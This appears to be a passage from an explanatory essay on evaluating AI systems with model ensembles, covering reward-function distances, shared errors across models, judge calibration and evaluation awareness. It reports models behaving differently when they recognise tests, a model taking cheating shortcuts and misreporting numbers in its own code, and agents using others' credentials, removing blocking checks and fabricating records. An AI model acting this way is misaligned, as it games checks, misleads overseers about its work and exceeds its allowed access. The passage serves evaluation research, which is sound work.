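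This ambiguity is often harmless while the environment stays the same, because the remaining candidates usually lead to the same best behaviour. It can become serious when the environment changes. Suppose pressing a button leads to outcome X or outcome Y equally often. One reward function gives each outcome 1 point, and another gives X 11 points and Y −9. Pressing the button is worth 1 point on average under both, so the agent's behaviour can't reveal which is right. In a new environment where the button leads to Y 90% of the time, pressing it is worth 1 point under the first function and −7 under the second.

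Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, a method that learns only from behaviour of this kind could infer any rewards for actions whose consequences have changed. The proof requires that rewards can depend on the outcome of an action and not just on the action. Asking people to compare X with Y directly would resolve the ambiguity in this example. Data from several environments can also help, and may help more than another kind of data from the same environment, since most kinds leave similar ambiguities there.

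### Measuring the distance between reward functions

To compare the members of an ensemble fairly, an evaluator has to remove the differences that don't matter. A 2020 method called EPIC first cancels out potential shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two functions' rewards over a chosen distribution of states and actions, and converts it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

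Equivalent functions have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and opposite ones 1.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove that a small EPIC distance can still allow a large loss, relative to the gap between the best and worst possible behaviour. Their own distances take into account how the environment responds to actions. One version replaces each reward with

average over next states s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γ · V(s′) ]

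where V is the value of a state to an agent that follows some fixed policy, such as acting at random. It then rescales both functions to the same overall size and measures how far apart they are. The result is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. It also limits, from above and below, how much an agent could lose by optimising one function when the other is correct. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

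Estimates from samples can be much less accurate. In a simulated control task with continuous movement, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.90 instead of 0. The estimate for two opposite functions was 1.71, and the method ranked all the functions in the expected order. An evaluator might therefore use these distances to find the most unusual member of an ensemble, but shouldn't rely on the exact figures. The distances between members also don't show how far any of them is from the true reward function.

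### Do separately trained models converge?

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues described underspecification, which lets models that look alike behave differently. Researchers have since found evidence that seemingly different models can also be alike.

Some of this evidence concerns models' internal representations. Kim and colleagues cite Jha and colleagues (2025), who showed that one can translate between different models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. They also cite Wolfram and Schein (2025), who found consistent activations at similar depths in different networks. Models that learn the same facts should represent them in similar ways, so similar representations don't necessarily mean similar errors. But nearly all the pairs of models in Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data also shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

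Varying the settings of a single model may add little variety. According to Kim and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the programs a language model writes for a task are less varied than those in its training data, and that changing the prompt or temperature doesn't fix this.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). With language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so this doesn't measure error directly, but it shows that adding more models can help very little. If 20 safety judges each flagged a quarter of responses with the same overlap, no judge would flag about a fifth of all responses.

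These results don't contradict D'Amour and colleagues, because models can differ where the training data leaves room and still share the errors it teaches.

### Systems that recognise a test

The settings in the previous section are also all tests, and models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. The chance that a model rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had nearly caught up with US ones in this respect within a few months.

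These figures show what models can recognise when asked, but not how often a model considers the question unprompted or whether it then behaves differently. The measurement also depends on the choice of transcripts. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts came from which model had written them.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes several studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice found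 that a single sentence could strongly affect Claude Fable 5.2, a recent model. In an environment that tempts models to cheat, it took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs without that statement and 53% with it. The experiment was quick and used only one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

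A simple model shows why adding settings doesn't solve the problem. Let q be the share of cases in which the system believes it is in a test, and h the rate of harmful behaviour. Then

rate in tests − rate in use = (q in tests − q in use) × (h if it believes so − h if it doesn't)

Suppose a system behaves harmfully 2% of the time when it believes it is in a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it believes it is in a test during 90% of tests and 10% of real use, the harmful rate is 2.8% in tests and 9.2% in use. Running 81 configurations instead of one would only give a more precise estimate of the 2.8%. Taking the worst configuration wouldn't help much, because the system would recognise nearly all of them as tests.

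New settings help if they differ in how recognisable they are as tests. If a more realistic test lowers recognition to 50%, the harmful rate rises to 6%, and a straight line through the two results correctly predicts 9.2% for real use. But the prediction depends on accurate estimates of q, and counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss some of the effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowing about evaluations may make models behave more safely even if they never mention being tested.

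The model also leaves out what the system believes the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the genuine warning for a planted attack.

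Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but naming the right or wrong objective changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions. The test situations don't exactly match real use, so the comparison is approximate. Still, the result means evaluators can't assume that tests always make a system look safer than it is, so they can't correct test results just by adding a safety margin in one direction.

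### Ways to widen an ensemble

The most obvious remedy, choosing members with different training data and from different model families, has a mixed record. Different pretraining made ensembles of reward models clearly better, but a policy still fooled four judges from different developers. Labels such as the developer's name are also a poor guide to whether models make errors independently. In Kim and colleagues' three data sets, the models' known characteristics, including developer and accuracy, explained only 34% to 61% of the variation in how similar their errors were. An evaluator therefore has to measure the errors on cases with known answers.

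Programs that check answers exactly can provide those known answers with little effort. Rentschler and Roberts found that, on maths problems, correct answers for even 1% of prompts can prevent most of the damage from a judge's errors. But such a program checks only what its author thought of. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 a programming task with a flawed speed test, the model did an unusual amount of the work outside the part of the program that the test measured.

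For open-ended responses, people have to check a sample, and they should do so separately for each system. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every combination of judge and model, because a judge can miss more of one model's errors than another's. If a judge catches a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then

true harmful rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

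Suppose the judge flags 10% of version A's responses and 8% of version B's, and its false positive rate f is 1% for both. If people find that the judge catches 90% of A's harmful responses but only 60% of B's, the true rates of harmful responses are about 10.1% for A and 11.9% for B, so A is safer even though the judge flags more of its responses.

Human checks can fail too, particularly when the checker relies on the model's own account. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest, so peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

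An evaluator can also test an ensemble by holding out one member, as climate scientists do in model-as-truth tests. The held-out member should come from a different family, since Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models shared much of their overrating when they had the same pretraining. If six members are equally good and vary in the same way, the held-out member's score will fall outside the range of the other five in a third of cases by chance, since any of the six is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. If it falls outside much more often than that, the ensemble's range is too narrow.

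### Allowing for "none of these models"

The shopping robot became certain of a wrong answer because it compared its two candidates only with each other. It could also have checked whether either predicted the data well. A packaging shopper would buy the flashy pack 10 times in a row only about 4% of the time, and 20 times in a row 0.2% of the time.

The ensemble can include this check as a catch-all candidate that makes no claim about her taste. It assumes only that she picks the flashy pack at some fixed rate between 0 and 100%, with all rates equally likely at first. The probability of n flashy purchases in a row is then 1/(n + 1). If the robot starts by giving this candidate a 10% probability and the other two 45% each, the catch-all rises to 32% after ten purchases and 85% after twenty. The catch-all has to be flexible, because one that always gave each pack a 50% chance would end up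 less probable than "packaging", which, though wrong, predicts the purchases better than a coin toss.

Milli and colleagues tested a simpler version. Their robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally and checks how many it would have followed if each had been the only order it had seen. If the robot has the right features, it should have followed nearly all of them. If the check fails, the robot treats its features as probably incomplete and continues to obey. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. An evaluator could similarly stop relying on a panel of judges if too many human verdicts matched none of the judges' predictions.

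However, these checks work only if the data contradicts the candidates. Alice's dirt-and-grass map contained no evidence about lava, and a test that the system recognises may contain no evidence about how it behaves in use. In that case, only evidence from outside the tests can help. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring of training and real use, and with AI agents that search for failures. According to Infobae, the agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them, and fabricated records.

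Without such evidence, the evaluator has to use judgement to estimate the probability that every model in the ensemble is wrong. Suppose the ensemble puts the chance of a serious failure at 1%. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that every model is wrong, and a 20% chance of serious failure in that case, the total is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. More than two thirds of the total comes from the case where every model is wrong, so the evaluator should report that part separately and let readers substitute their own estimates.
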